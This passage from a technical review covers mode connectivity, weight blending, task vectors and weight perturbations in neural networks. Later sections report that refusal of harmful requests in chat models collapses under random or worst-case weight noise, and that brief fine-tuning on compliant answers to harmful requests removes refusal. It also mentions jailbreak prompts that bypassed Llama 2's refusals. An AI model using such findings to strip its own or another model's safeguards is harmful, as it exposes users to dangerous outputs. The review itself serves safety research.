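Language models were less stable, and more pretraining sometimes made them even less stable. Altıntaş and colleagues fine-tuned copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, the copy with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. On one of these, in which the model has to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, that copy also had the best accuracy after fine-tuning, 91% compared with 84% for the earliest copy.

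OLMo-1B showed a similar pattern when fine-tuned on GSM8K. Barriers were higher for copies taken later in its pretraining, which covered 3 trillion tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that long pretraining may make a model brittle, but they did not test this.

These results fit Liu and colleagues' experiment on OLMo-2-1B, in which a tiny change before further training altered a third of the generated texts. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because theirs measured text and this one measured barriers, but in both, most of the difference arose during the training that followed the change.

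### Reordering neurons

Networks trained from different random starting weights almost always have a barrier between them. One reason is that the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. A small network can compute |x|, the size of a number without its sign, with two ReLU neurons, one active for positive inputs and the other for negative inputs:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Suppose network A has two neurons with input weights 1 and −1, and network B has the same neurons in the opposite order. The two networks give the same output for every input. In a half-and-half blend, each neuron's input weight averages to 0, so the blend outputs 0 for every input. Swapping B's two neurons makes B identical to A, which removes the barrier.

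In larger networks, a procedure called weight matching looks for the best order by pairing each neuron in B with a neuron in A that has similar incoming and outgoing weights. Reordering one layer affects the next, so the procedure goes through the layers repeatedly until the pairings stop changing.

In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that reordering would remove the barriers between independently trained networks in general. Ainsworth and colleagues then demonstrated this for some image classifiers. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) reports that the demonstration required layer normalisation and networks 16 to 32 times wider than usual, although later work extended it to other types of normalisation. Kiss and colleagues found that ResNet-20 networks of normal or double width still had large barriers between them after reordering.

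Neuron order does not explain the barriers that grow from a single small change either. Altıntaş and colleagues applied weight matching to their pairs of networks, which had started with their neurons in the same order, and it did not lower the barriers. The changed networks had probably learned something different, though a better matching method might still find an order that lowers them.

Kiss and colleagues also found a small improvement near the ends of the line. They trained 100 ResNet-20 networks at 16 times the usual width on CIFAR-10, reordered them in pairs, and mixed 10% of one network into the other. Test accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points on average, or about 18 more correct images out of 10,000. Without reordering, the same mixture lowered accuracy by 0.07 points, and an equally long step in a random direction left it unchanged. Mixing raised accuracy more, by about 1.5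 points, after they removed 95% of the weights, which had cut average accuracy from 94.5% to 74.6%. The most accurate network on the line can therefore be a blend, even where the midpoint is worse than either end.

A straight line between two networks usually has low loss only if they shared an early stage of training or have been aligned in this way. A curved path can have low loss without either. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, built low-loss curves between independently trained image generators, and between models that match images with text, without aligning them.

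### Transformers and models with billions of weights

Transformers can be rearranged in more ways than simpler networks without changing their outputs, so reordering neurons is not enough to align them. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) used two further kinds of rearrangement in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*.

The first involves the residual stream, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. After rewriting the normalisation layers in an equivalent form, one can rotate the coordinates of this vector and cancel the rotation by adjusting every matrix that reads from or writes to the vector.

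Attention heads, the parts that compute a model's attention patterns, give similar freedom. A head uses two of its matrices, Q and K, only through the product QKᵀ. For any invertible matrix M,

(QM)(M⁻¹Kᵀ) = QKᵀ,

so Q and K can look completely different in two models whose attention works in the same way.

Theus and colleagues first matched the weights of two transformers as closely as possible, then adjusted the alignment by gradient descent to lower the loss of blends near the midpoint. For small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, the loss barrier was 1.69 without alignment, 0.45 when the alignment could only reorder units, and 0.00 when it could also use rotations. For two small six-layer GPT-2 models, the barriers were 4.35, 1.58 and 0.41, in the same order.

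*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) extended the method to much larger models by adjusting both networks instead of one. The table gives the resulting barriers.

| Pair of models | Barrier without alignment | Barrier with alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 4.60 | 0.23 |
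| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| Hugging Face test models, 1.8 billion | 7.50 | 0.55 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 8.10 | 1.53 |
| ViT-Large (images) | 6.47 | 0.66 |

Perplexity, a common score for language models, equals *e* raised to the power of the loss. With a barrier of 0.18, the worst blend therefore has about 1.2 times the perplexity of the endpoints, and with a barrier of 1.53, about 4.6 times. Size alone does not determine the barrier, because the largest Pythia models and the OLMo models have almost the same number of weights but very different barriers. The two Pythia models in each pair were also trained on nearly the same text, one on the full dataset and the other on a version without duplicates.

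These barriers are low partly because Li and Shen adjusted the alignment to lower the loss on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and then measured the barrier on held-out articles from the same collection. This tuning affects how the loss changes along the line. The next table shows the loss on the first half of the line for two of the language-model pairs, calculated from their perplexities, and the accuracy of a mid-sized vision transformer, ViT-Base.

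| λ | Pythia-6.9B, not aligned (loss) | Pythia-6.9B, aligned (loss) | 1.8B pair, not aligned (loss) | ViT-Base, not aligned (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.60 | 2.58 | 2.75 | 84.6% |
| 0.1 | 2.79 | 2.27 | 2.96 | 75.9% |
| 0.2 | 3.38 | 2.29 | 4.76 | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 4.53 | 2.41 | 9.06 | 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 5.77 | 2.60 | 9.94 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 6.32 | 2.75 | 10.24 | 0.1% |

In the aligned Pythia pair, the loss drops well below that of either endpoint network before rising again toward the midpoint. Alignment does not change the endpoint networks' outputs, so the drop most likely comes from fitting the blends to WikiText. The standard barrier is measured only from the endpoints' loss to the midpoint's. The rise is 0.48 when measured from the lower points at λ = 0.1 and 0.9, more than twice the reported barrier.

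In the unaligned columns, performance can fail suddenly on the way to an unrelated network. ViT-Base's accuracy falls from 76% to less than 1% within a tenth of the line. Accuracy is a threshold metric, so this drop could exaggerate a gradual change. But loss is continuous, and for the 1.8-billion-weight pair it also rises steeply, with more than half of the total increase between λ = 0.2 and 0.3. Pythia-6.9B's loss rises more evenly.

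These steps are not small relative to the length of the weight vector. Two long lists of unrelated random numbers, treated as vectors, are nearly at right angles. If the same holds for the weight vectors of two trained networks, and these have equal length, the distance between them is about 1.4 times that length, so a tenth of the line changes the weights by about 14%. That is close to the 15–16% that Shiromani measured for supervised fine-tuning. At that distance the two language-model pairs had lost little, and the collapse came further along the line.

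### Equal loss with different strategies

The average loss on a dataset can stay nearly flat along the line between two networks even if behaviour changes on a few inputs. Suppose that one test item in 10,000 is a dangerous request, and that the loss on those items rises by 5. The model may have stopped refusing such requests altogether, but the average loss rises by only 0.0005, which nobody would report as a barrier.

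Some evidence suggests that barriers do correspond to differences in behaviour. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied BERT models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training data and the random starting weights of the final layer. Standard fine-tuning of this kind often produces models with similar scores on ordinary test questions.

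The models differed on a harder test called HANS, which includes pairs of sentences that share the same words but have different meanings, such as "the dog scared the cat" and "the cat scared the dog". Some models used sentence structure, while others relied mostly on whether the words matched and so wrongly classified one sentence in such pairs as implying the other.

Juneja and colleagues found that lines between models with the same strategy usually had no barrier, while lines between the two groups crossed one, even though they measured the loss on ordinary questions, where both strategies work well. They could sort the models into groups using only the largest barrier between any two points on the connecting line. A model's group predicted its score on HANS much better than the sharpness of the loss around it did. Models that recognise paraphrases split in a similar way. As their fine-tuning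 continued, those near the boundary sometimes changed groups, but those near the centre of a group became more firmly part of it.

This also means that fine-tuning two networks from a shared starting point does not guarantee that the loss stays flat along the line between them, which matters when merging models by averaging their weights.

The same study also provides evidence against relying on barriers to detect changes in behaviour. On lines between two word-matching models, there was no barrier on ordinary questions, but the loss on HANS, which tests unusual sentences, fell considerably towards the middle. Accuracy on HANS changed less clearly and did not always improve along with the loss.

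*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) examined networks that rely on different features of their input, for example a cue that happens to correlate with the correct label. Simple curved paths of low loss could connect such networks, but straight lines could not. So the way a network solves a task can change completely along a path without any rise in loss. The paper also conjectures that if no straight low-loss line connects two networks, even after allowing for symmetries such as neuron order, the networks must work in different ways. The conjecture does not rule out that two networks connected by such a line also work differently.

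The most direct check is to count the inputs on which two networks disagree, as Frankle and colleagues did for their copied networks. In ordinary networks, the two copies generally disagreed on about as many images with a barrier as without one. In networks from which most of the weights had been removed before the final training, the copies disagreed less when there was no barrier. For ResNet-20, disagreement fell from about 1,100 test images in 10,000 to about 350 when the barrier vanished. Accuracy also improved, which leaves fewer errors to disagree about, but this explains only part of the drop, because disagreement also fell from half of the maximum possible at the given accuracy to about a fifth.

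Altıntaş and colleagues compared the networks' internal signals instead of their answers. Pairs with higher barriers usually had less similar signals in their last layers, so a barrier is some indication of how the networks differ. But pairs with no barrier still had different internal signals. They suggest this is probably because such networks can perform differently on individual examples.

More recently, Li and Shen tested their blended Pythia models on three common-sense and science benchmarks. The aligned pair with 1 billion weights had a barrier of only 0.23 on WikiText, but its blend scored 56% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, against 71% for the original model. Each PIQA question has two options, so guessing gives 50%. On easy science questions from the ARC benchmark, the score fell from 57% to 37%.

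Alignment still helped, since the unaligned blend scored 54% and 29%. Li and Shen attribute the remaining drop in accuracy to the limited text they used for alignment and expect more training to reduce it. The barrier was also not quite zero, but a modest rise of 0.23 in average loss on Wikipedia text came with a drop in PIQA accuracy that erased most of the model's advantage over guessing.

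## Adding, subtracting and averaging fine-tuned weights

Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model often have little or no loss barrier on the straight line between their weights. Developers use this to make new models without further training, by adding, subtracting and scaling the weight changes from fine-tuning. Because they can set the size of each change exactly, their experiments show how behaviour responds as a change grows.

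### Task vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined a task vector as a model's weights after fine-tuning minus its weights before:

τ = w_fine-tuned − w_pretrained.

A new model then has the weights

w_new = w_pretrained + λτ,

where the coefficient λ sets the size of the change. If fine-tuning moved one weight from 2.0 to 2.3, the task vector's entry for that weight is 0.3. With λ = 0.5 the weight becomes 2.15, and with λ = −1 it becomes 1.7. There are three basic operations:

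- Scaling: values of λ between 0 and 1 stop partway to the fine-tuned model, λ = 1 reproduces it, and larger values overshoot it.
- Negation: a negative λ moves the weights in the opposite direction, to weaken whatever the fine-tuning taught.
- Addition: several vectors from the same pretrained model go into one new model, w_pretrained + λ(τ_A + τ_B).

To test negation, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic online comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the task vector from the original model lowered the share to 0.8% and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size changed neither figure. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict toxic comments badly, also removed the toxic outputs, but it raised perplexity above 10 billion, which made the model useless.

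"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" tested addition on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using eight image-classification tasks. Models built by adding two task vectors kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the separate fine-tuned models. The best model built from all eight kept 91.2%.

### When effects add up

The first-order approximation introduced earlier, f(w + d) ≈ f(w) + J·d, predicts this kind of result. For a weight change of aτ_A + bτ_B it gives

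f(w) + a·Jτ_A + b·Jτ_B.

Each vector contributes what it would contribute alone, in proportion to its coefficient. For larger changes, curvature adds three more terms:

½a²·τ_AᵀHτ_A + ½b²·τ_BᵀHτ_B + ab·τ_AᵀHτ_B,

where H contains the second derivatives of the output. The terms in a² and b² arise even with one vector alone. The cross term, ab·τ_AᵀHτ_B, arises only when both vectors are present, and it makes their joint effect differ from the sum of their separate effects.

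A model has three weights, p, q and s, all equal to 1. Its output is p·s on task A and q·s on task B, and both tasks need an output of 1.44. Fine-tuning on A raises p and s to 1.2, and fine-tuning on B raises q and s to 1.2. Either change alone gives the right output on its own task, since 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. Adding both change vectors to the original weights raises p and q to 1.2 but s to 1.4, so both outputs overshoot to 1.68. The table shows how much A's output rises for vectors of this size and for smaller and larger ones.

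| Change to each weight | A's vector alone | B's vector alone | Both vectors | Cross term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 14 | 4 |

The cross term grows with the square of the step, making up 3% of the joint effect in the top row and 29% in the bottom row. But at a step of 0.2, most of the overshoot comes from B's vector changing A's output directly through the shared weight s. That is a first-order effect, so the effects of two vectors can add almost perfectly and still interfere with each other's tasks. Here, lowering the coefficient λ to 0.67 corrects the overshoot and returns both outputs to 1.44. Researchers usually tune λ when they combine vectors.

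Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks were nearly at right angles to each other, except for similar tasks such as reading handwritten digits and house numbers. They suggest that this limits interference when the vectors are added. Vectors at right angles can still interfere, however. If a model's output is the product p·s of two parameters, a vector that changes only p is at right angles to one that changes only s, but adding both produces a cross term, so their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects.

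*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) tested whether the first-order approximation fully explains the results with CLIP. It applied the same task vectors to a linearised CLIP, in which cross terms cannot occur. Accuracy after addition was clearly lower than in the ordinary model, so the ordinary model's success depends partly on curvature. But the linearised model kept a larger share of its single-task accuracy and did better at negation, as expected with less interference.

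### Behaviour as the coefficient rises

A dose-response curve plots behaviour against λ. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to express a high or low level of each of five personality traits, such as extraversion. They added each of the ten resulting vectors to the original model at 20 values of λ from 0.1 to 2. A GPT model graded the results of a personality interview on a five-point scale.

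The correlation between the coefficient λ and the trait score was above 0.9, and agreeableness ranged from 1.1 to 4.9. The trait kept getting stronger after λ passed 1, while the ability to follow instructions stayed stable. A single jump between two flat levels would give a correlation of at most about 0.87, so one sudden switch is unlikely, but the trait could still have changed fairly steeply over part of the range.

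Subtracting the vectors gave less orderly results than adding them. Subtracting the "high" vectors lowered all five scores, as expected. Subtracting the "low" vectors should have raised them, and Sun and colleagues write that it did, but the scores they report fell for all five traits. For agreeableness, the original model scored 4.24. Adding the "low" vector gave 1.33 and subtracting it gave 3.60. Steps in opposite directions both lowered the score, so the response was not linear. The altered models also tended to answer that an AI has no feelings. Sun and colleagues think that all the vectors contain general conversational skills, which subtraction damages.

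Control also weakened when they combined five vectors, one for each trait. The average correlation was then 0.58, or 0.65 when they randomly deleted half of each vector's entries and scaled up the rest to compensate. They attribute the drop to overlap between the vectors, which had cosine similarities above 0.3. They also kept each coefficient between 0.1 and 0.4, because instruction-following declined when the five added up to more than 2. This narrower range may explain part of the drop, since narrowing the range usually lowers a correlation by itself.

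Changing a single weight matrix can also change a trait. Noël, in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, found that in ten of eleven open models with 1 to 14 billion weights, sycophancy (the tendency to defer to a user's opinion even when it is wrong) depended mainly on one matrix. Reducing how much that matrix amplifies its input along the direction it amplifies most made sycophantic choices steadily rarer, and increasing it induced them.

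In *Look the Other Way*, Özçelik, de Ruiter and Grisoni (2025) tracked both the intended effect of subtracting a task vector and a side effect. They trained a small language model on 1.5 million drug-like molecules written as strings of characters, then fine-tuned it on molecules that lacked a desired property. They subtracted the resulting task vector so that the model would generate molecules with the property. They did this for 20 design tasks, with 19 coefficients per task, and generated 100,000 molecules each time.

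The share of valid strings fell as λ rose. The share of molecules that met the goal increased, levelled off at a λ of about 0.3 to 0.5, and then declined as the model lost its ability to write molecules. At λ = 0.5, average validity was 79% when a molecule could have several spellings, down from 95% for the original model, and 59% when each molecule had only one standard spelling, down from 96%.

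Although each string is either valid or invalid, these curves were gradual, perhaps because each point averages 100,000 strings. The failure rate rises predictably, but these averages are little help in predicting when a particular molecule's string becomes invalid.

### A change of mode behind a smooth score

Some developers release two versions of a model, one that answers directly and one that first writes out long reasoning. Yang, Si and colleagues (2026) blended the two versions of Qwen3-4B in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*. The table shows averages over five mathematics tests. An answer counts as containing explicit reasoning if it includes the marker that opens the reasoning section.

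| Share of the reasoning model (λ) | Accuracy | Answers with explicit reasoning | Length relative to the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% | 0% | 38% |
| 0.3 | 81.0% | 0% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 85.3% | 64% | 53% |
| 0.7 | 89.9% | 100% | 73% |
| 1 | 88.2% | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy changes by no more than five points between neighbouring rows, but the use of explicit reasoning goes from never to always between λ = 0.3 and 0.7. A steadily rising logit margin for the marker could produce this switch. Yang and colleagues found some support for gradual change inside the model, where the main direction of variation in the internal state at the marker had a correlation of 0.974 with λ. The table includes only three blends, too few to show how steep the switch is between them.

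Blends of two 7-billion-weight models, Qwen2.5-Math and a DeepSeek reasoning model, behaved less evenly. At λ = 0.5, explicit reasoning appeared in 71% of answers to easy school problems, 13% of those to harder ones and none of those to problems from AIME, a difficult American competition. The λ at which explicit reasoning appeared therefore depended on the prompt. On the 2024 AIME problems, the average answer grew from about 3,500 tokens at λ = 0.3 to 15,300 at λ = 0.5, while accuracy fell from 23% to 20%.

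*MI-Distillation* (2026) compared the reasoning texts themselves, using blends based on two models with 3 billion weights. It converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured the distances between texts. Neighbouring values of λ gave similar texts, and the difference grew towards the two ends. This supports gradual change overall, although such a measure could easily miss a discrete feature such as a reasoning marker.

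### Averaging in practice

Weight averaging is useful enough to be routine. Song and Zheng trace it partly to a 2018 method that averages several checkpoints from one training run, and note that merged language models have topped public leaderboards. In 2022, Wortsman and colleagues introduced "model soups", which average models fine-tuned from the same starting model with different training settings. A soup can be more accurate than the best single model and takes no more compute to run. "Rewarded soups", introduced in 2023, average models trained by reinforcement learning on different rewards, and changing the proportions of the models trades one reward against another.

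In *Task Vector Descent*, Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained a model on one kind of data at a time and kept only a fraction λ of each weight change before moving on to the next kind. With a Qwen model of 3 billion weights and four types of puzzle, keeping 40% of each change raised the average gain in score from 30 to 42 percentage points. The models at these intermediate points therefore still worked, and were often better overall than the models at either end of the change.

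Smaller steps alone do not explain this. In a similar experiment with GPT-2 on text from ten fields, keeping 60% of each change reduced the loss by 0.463 bits per token, compared with 0.386 for keeping the whole change and 0.412 for training with a learning rate 60% as high.

### Where blending fails

Baumann and colleagues also looked for the point where blending stops working. They fine-tuned SmolLM2, a model of 1.7 billion weights, on mathematics problems and saved 15 checkpoints, the last after 20,000 training steps. When they blended each checkpoint with the original model, GSM8K accuracy changed smoothly, with no pronounced dip between the two models.

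Blends of Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder failed badly. The Coder models are Qwen2.5 models trained further on about 5.5 trillion tokens. At all three sizes tested (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters), every blend did worse than both of the models it combined, on programming and on general benchmarks.

| 7-billion-weight models | Programming problems solved | Average on four general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
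| Qwen2.5 | 63.4% | 68.8% |
| Blend with 40% Coder | 18.2% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 68.8% | 65.1% |

The drop in programming could partly be a threshold effect. But the general benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the blend lost about two-thirds of the general model's advantage over random guessing, which would score about 31%.

The blends were spaced 0.2 apart, so it is unclear where the decline begins. A blend with 1% Coder might work well. The result shows that a large step between two good, related models can pass through bad ones, but it gives no evidence that a tiny step is dangerous.

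Shared ancestry is a precondition for success, but it does not separate the successes from the failures, because the Coder models have it too. Park and Cho (2026) explain in *Platonic Task Arithmetic* that task vectors can be added only if they start from the same pretrained weights. Otherwise their entries do not correspond, even if fine-tuning changes the models' behaviour in similar ways.

Distance is a more promising explanation. Song and Zheng give a bound for the midpoint of two models:

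loss at the midpoint − average loss of the ends ≤ (M/8) × (distance between the ends)²,

where M is a limit on how sharply the loss curves. Doubling the distance quadruples the damage that the bound allows, although the actual damage may be much smaller.

The measurements fit this explanation but do not prove it. Yang and colleagues report a cosine similarity above 0.99 between their two Qwen3 models in every layer. If the weights have equal overall size, the distance between them is less than about 14% of that size. In other models, Shiromani measured a similar distance for supervised fine-tuning and more than twice as much for long stretches of pretraining. If the Coder models' weights moved that far, blending them could have done much more damage, but Baumann and colleagues do not report the distance.

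The learning rate used in fine-tuning may also matter. When Ilharco and colleagues raised it, models built by adding task vectors lost accuracy faster than the separate fine-tuned models did. Models that work well alone can therefore combine badly if they were fine-tuned at a high enough learning rate.

The amount of training is hard to separate from these two factors. In another experiment, Baumann and colleagues trained a model of 124 million weights, starting from random values, on stretches of up to a billion tokens from a single field. Keeping 80% of the change after each of the longest stretches still worked better than keeping all of it. The Coder training was roughly 5,000 times as long, but the model size and data were also different. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time between the two extremes.

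### From successful merges to small changes in general

Successful merges are weaker evidence for general smoothness than their number suggests, partly because researchers select them. Ilharco and colleagues chose λ using held-out data. For four language tasks, they also tried vectors from 427 public models and kept the best for each task, which raised the average score from 78.1 to 78.6. The best-known recipe for model soups adds a model only if doing so does not lower held-out accuracy. These procedures show that good combinations exist, but merging a random pair of models could give much worse results.

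Tuning λ can also make a bad vector look harmless. At λ = 0 the model is unchanged, so a search over coefficients can always avoid severe damage by choosing a value close to zero. A full curve over a fixed range of λ, like those from the personality and molecule experiments, is more informative than the result at the best λ alone.

The direction of the change is also special, because a task vector, unlike an arbitrary weight change, leads to a model that training has already made good at something. A change of the same size in the worst-case direction may do far more harm, but merging experiments do not search for that direction.

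Most merges are evaluated on common tasks, where rare behaviours have little effect on the score. Subtracting task vectors from the largest CLIP model lowered its accuracy on ImageNet, the control task, from 75.5% to 72.9%, which Ilharco and colleagues reasonably call a small loss. On a test of 50,000 images, that is a net loss of 1,300 correct answers, and more answers than that may have changed.

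Sampling can also miss rare harmful outputs. Ilharco and colleagues estimated toxicity from 1,000 outputs per model and found eight toxic outputs (0.8%) after subtraction. If a merged model produced no harmful output in 1,000 attempts, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 harmful outputs in a million.

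## Random directions, worst-case directions and single weights

Merging experiments test only directions that training produced. Researchers have also moved the parameters of trained models in random directions, in the most damaging directions they could find, and along single weights. Curvature explains much of how these directions differ in their effects.

### Curvature

Near the end of training, the slope of the loss is small, so a short step changes the loss mainly through its curvature. Leaving out the slope, and with H again standing for the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian), a step d gives

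L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + ½·dᵀHd.

The Hessian H of a network with n weights has n perpendicular eigenvectors, each with its own curvature λ. A step of length e along one of them raises the loss by ½e²λ. The worst-case step follows the eigenvector with the highest curvature, λmax, and raises the loss by ½e²·λmax.

A random step divides its length among all n directions. The squared parts add up to e², so each direction gets e²/n on average, and the average rise in the loss is

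½e²·trace(H)/n,

where trace(H) is the sum of all the curvatures.

Suppose a network has a million weights, and its loss has a curvature of 100 in ten directions and 0.001 in all the others. The ten steep directions and the remaining directions each contribute about 1,000 to the trace. A random step of length 1 therefore raises the loss by about ½ × 2,000/1,000,000 = 0.001. A worst-case step of the same length raises it by ½ × 100 = 50, which is 50,000 times as much. A random step would have to be about 224 times as long to raise the loss by the same amount.

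Random steps in this network also do similar amounts of damage. Fewer than one in a thousand would do even twice the average, so testing a hundred random directions would not reveal the ten steep ones.

For a behaviour that training did not directly optimise, the slope may matter more than the curvature. If the logit margin between refusing and complying has gradient g, a step of length e directly against the gradient lowers the margin by e‖g‖. A random step of the same length changes it by only about e‖g‖/√n, up or down, where n is the number of weights. For 7 billion weights, √n is about 84,000.

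### Refusal under random noise

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested how random weight changes affect whether chat models refuse harmful requests, as they are trained to do. They used four open models with 7 to 8 billion weights each. For each layer, they drew random noise, scaled it to the length of that layer's weights, and multiplied it by a number α between −0.5 and 0.5, so the noise was at most half as long as the weights. They divided this range into 20 steps and gave each altered model 80 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection. An answer counted as a refusal if it contained one of a list of stock phrases.

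All four models refused as reliably as before when their weights stayed close to the original values, a region Peng and colleagues named the "safety basin". Refusal dropped so steeply further out that they compare the curve to a step function. By contrast, they describe the decline in Llama 2's scores on three multiple-choice subjects as gradual.

The grid is too coarse to show how abrupt the drop is. Neighbouring points differ by about 5% of the length of the weights, whereas Shiromani measured changes of under 0.2% for whole stages of reinforcement learning. At least 25 changes of that size would fit between neighbouring points, so a drop that looks abrupt on this grid could be gradual on the scale of real fine-tuning.

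Scoring each answer as pass or fail can also make the drop look sharper. Suppose the margin in favour of refusing starts between 3 and 5, depending on the request, and falls by 64α², because damage from curvature grows with the square of the step. At α = 0.2 the average margin has fallen from 4 to 1.4, but the model still refuses every request. At α = 0.25 it refuses half of them, and at α = 0.3 none. The score stays flat and then drops to zero within two grid steps, although every margin shrinks smoothly from the start. Researchers can't distinguish this from a truly abrupt change using refusal scores alone, but they could by measuring margins on a finer grid.

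Searching for stock phrases also counts gibberish as a failure to refuse, because gibberish contains no refusal phrase. Llama 2 wrote gibberish at α = ±0.5. This does not explain the whole drop, because the model's text stayed fluent up to about α = ±0.4. At α = −0.25 it began, in clear English, to comply with a request that the original model refused. At α = 0.25 it still refused, so the edge was closer on the negative side. The curve had a similar shape when Peng and colleagues used a classifier to label the answers as safe or unsafe instead.

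The width of the flat region also depends on the input. Chat models usually run with a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. Peng and colleagues summarise each curve by the average percentage of requests refused over the whole range of α. For one Mistral model, this average was 74% with the default system prompt and 21% without one, although both tests used the same weights and the same kind of noise.

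Some inputs had no flat region. Six prompts from a public collection reportedly got past Llama 2's refusals, and four of them worked on the original weights. Some slightly altered copies of the model resisted the prompts much better. Six prompts are a very small sample, but the result makes sense if these prompts barely get the model to comply, since a small change in the weights can then make it refuse again.

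### Flat regions for other abilities

The contrast between refusal and other abilities may come from the scoring. Peng and colleagues tested the three school subjects on only one model along one random direction, and the scores did not decline steadily from the centre. The algebra score also peaked at α = 0.2. Chen and colleagues attribute the gradual curves to likelihood-based scoring, which is smooth, as explained earlier. With right-or-wrong scoring, they found flat regions for mathematics, programming and general knowledge as well as for refusal.

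In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the flat region for refusal was as wide as the region for general knowledge, and the region for programming was narrower. In a Mistral model with 8 billion weights, the region for refusal was much narrower than the region for general knowledge.

Larger models tolerated more noise. Chen and colleagues compared six Qwen2.5 models and found no clear flat region in the smallest, which has 0.5 billion weights. The 32-billion-weight model tolerated nearly twice as much noise per weight as the 7-billion one. Noise of size σ in each of n weights is a step of length σ√n, so the larger model could move about four times as far. The curvature formula predicts that this noise raises the loss by ½σ²·trace(H) on average. If the formula held at these distances, the larger model would have about a quarter of the total curvature, trace(H), despite having over four times as many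 weights. Peng and colleagues also found a wider flat region in Llama 2 with 13 billion weights than with 7 billion.

Chen and colleagues then estimated what share of all directions is harmless by sampling random directions for Qwen2.5-7B. They used the Clopper–Pearson method, which calculates a range for the true share from a sample. They conclude with 99% confidence that over 90% of directions leave the refusal score exactly unchanged at a noise level of 0.01, and over 65% at 0.02.

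As noted earlier, a noise level of 0.01 is hard to reconcile with the model's programming scores. Chen and colleagues say elsewhere that the refusal score is constant only up to 0.001. The evidence that most directions behave alike is therefore stronger than the evidence for the distance at which they do.

The result also gives no information about the worst directions. If every sampled direction had left refusal unchanged, 51 samples would have been enough for the 90% conclusion. In the million-weight example above, even billions of random directions would almost certainly include none that caused 1% or more of the worst-case damage.

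### Worst-case and fine-tuning directions

Chen and colleagues had to search for damaging directions by repeatedly adjusting a step to increase the loss, while keeping the step the same length as the random noise. In all three models, every ability they measured had collapsed at the smallest step they tested.

This confirms that very harmful directions exist, but it doesn't show that the collapse is abrupt. If the search used the same spacing as the published scores for random noise, the smallest step was 0.0005 per weight, or about 42 units long in a model with 7 billion weights. That is longer than the change in weights from the Qwen2.5-7B base model to its chat version. Performance could have declined gradually within that first step.

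Chen and colleagues also followed three fine-tuning directions from the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, stretching each to the same lengths as the noise:

- Towards a version that can handle very long documents, refusal stayed flat for about as far as in random directions.
- Towards a model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, the flat regions were narrower.
- Towards a model fine-tuned for ten steps on answers that comply with harmful requests, refusal collapsed quickly, but mathematics, programming and general knowledge stayed intact.

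The last direction is therefore close to the worst case for refusal but nearly harmless to the other abilities, which shows that a region can be steep for one behaviour and flat for another along the same direction.

The table compares the lengths of several weight changes with the random noise that Qwen2.5-7B tolerates, according to Chen and colleagues.

| Change to the weights | Length |
|---|---|
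| Random noise of 0.003 per weight | 251 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B to a DeepSeek reasoning model | 359 |
| Qwen2.5-7B chat model to its long-document version | 152 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base model to chat model | 26 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, lower learning rate | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning on AdvBench | 0.071 |

Chen and colleagues say that common fine-tuning stays within the flat region, although the DeepSeek model in their table does not. But comparing total lengths is misleading, because a short change can move the model further in the direction that matters than much longer, harmless noise. Random noise with a total length of 251 moves the model by about 0.003 along any one direction chosen in advance. The AdvBench fine-tuning was thousands of times shorter, but it moved the model by 0.071 along its own direction, about 24 times as far.

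In Chen and colleagues' measurements on a small GPT-2 model, random noise of 0.035 per weight raised the loss on web text from 3.05 to 7.41. Fine-tuning on four ordinary datasets raised it to between 7.41 and 8.53 with a change a hundredth as long. Chen and colleagues suggest that noise should do more harm than ordinary fine-tuning, because fine-tuning aims to improve the model, but these results do not support that for steps of equal length.

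The two kinds of robustness are still related. Chen and colleagues trained another copy of the small model while adding fresh noise to its weights at every step. Its loss was slightly higher at first, at 3.11, but rose only to 3.52 under the same noise. After the same amount of movement in fine-tuning, its loss was between 4.57 and 6.69. Training can therefore widen the flat region, and doing so gave some protection against forgetting.

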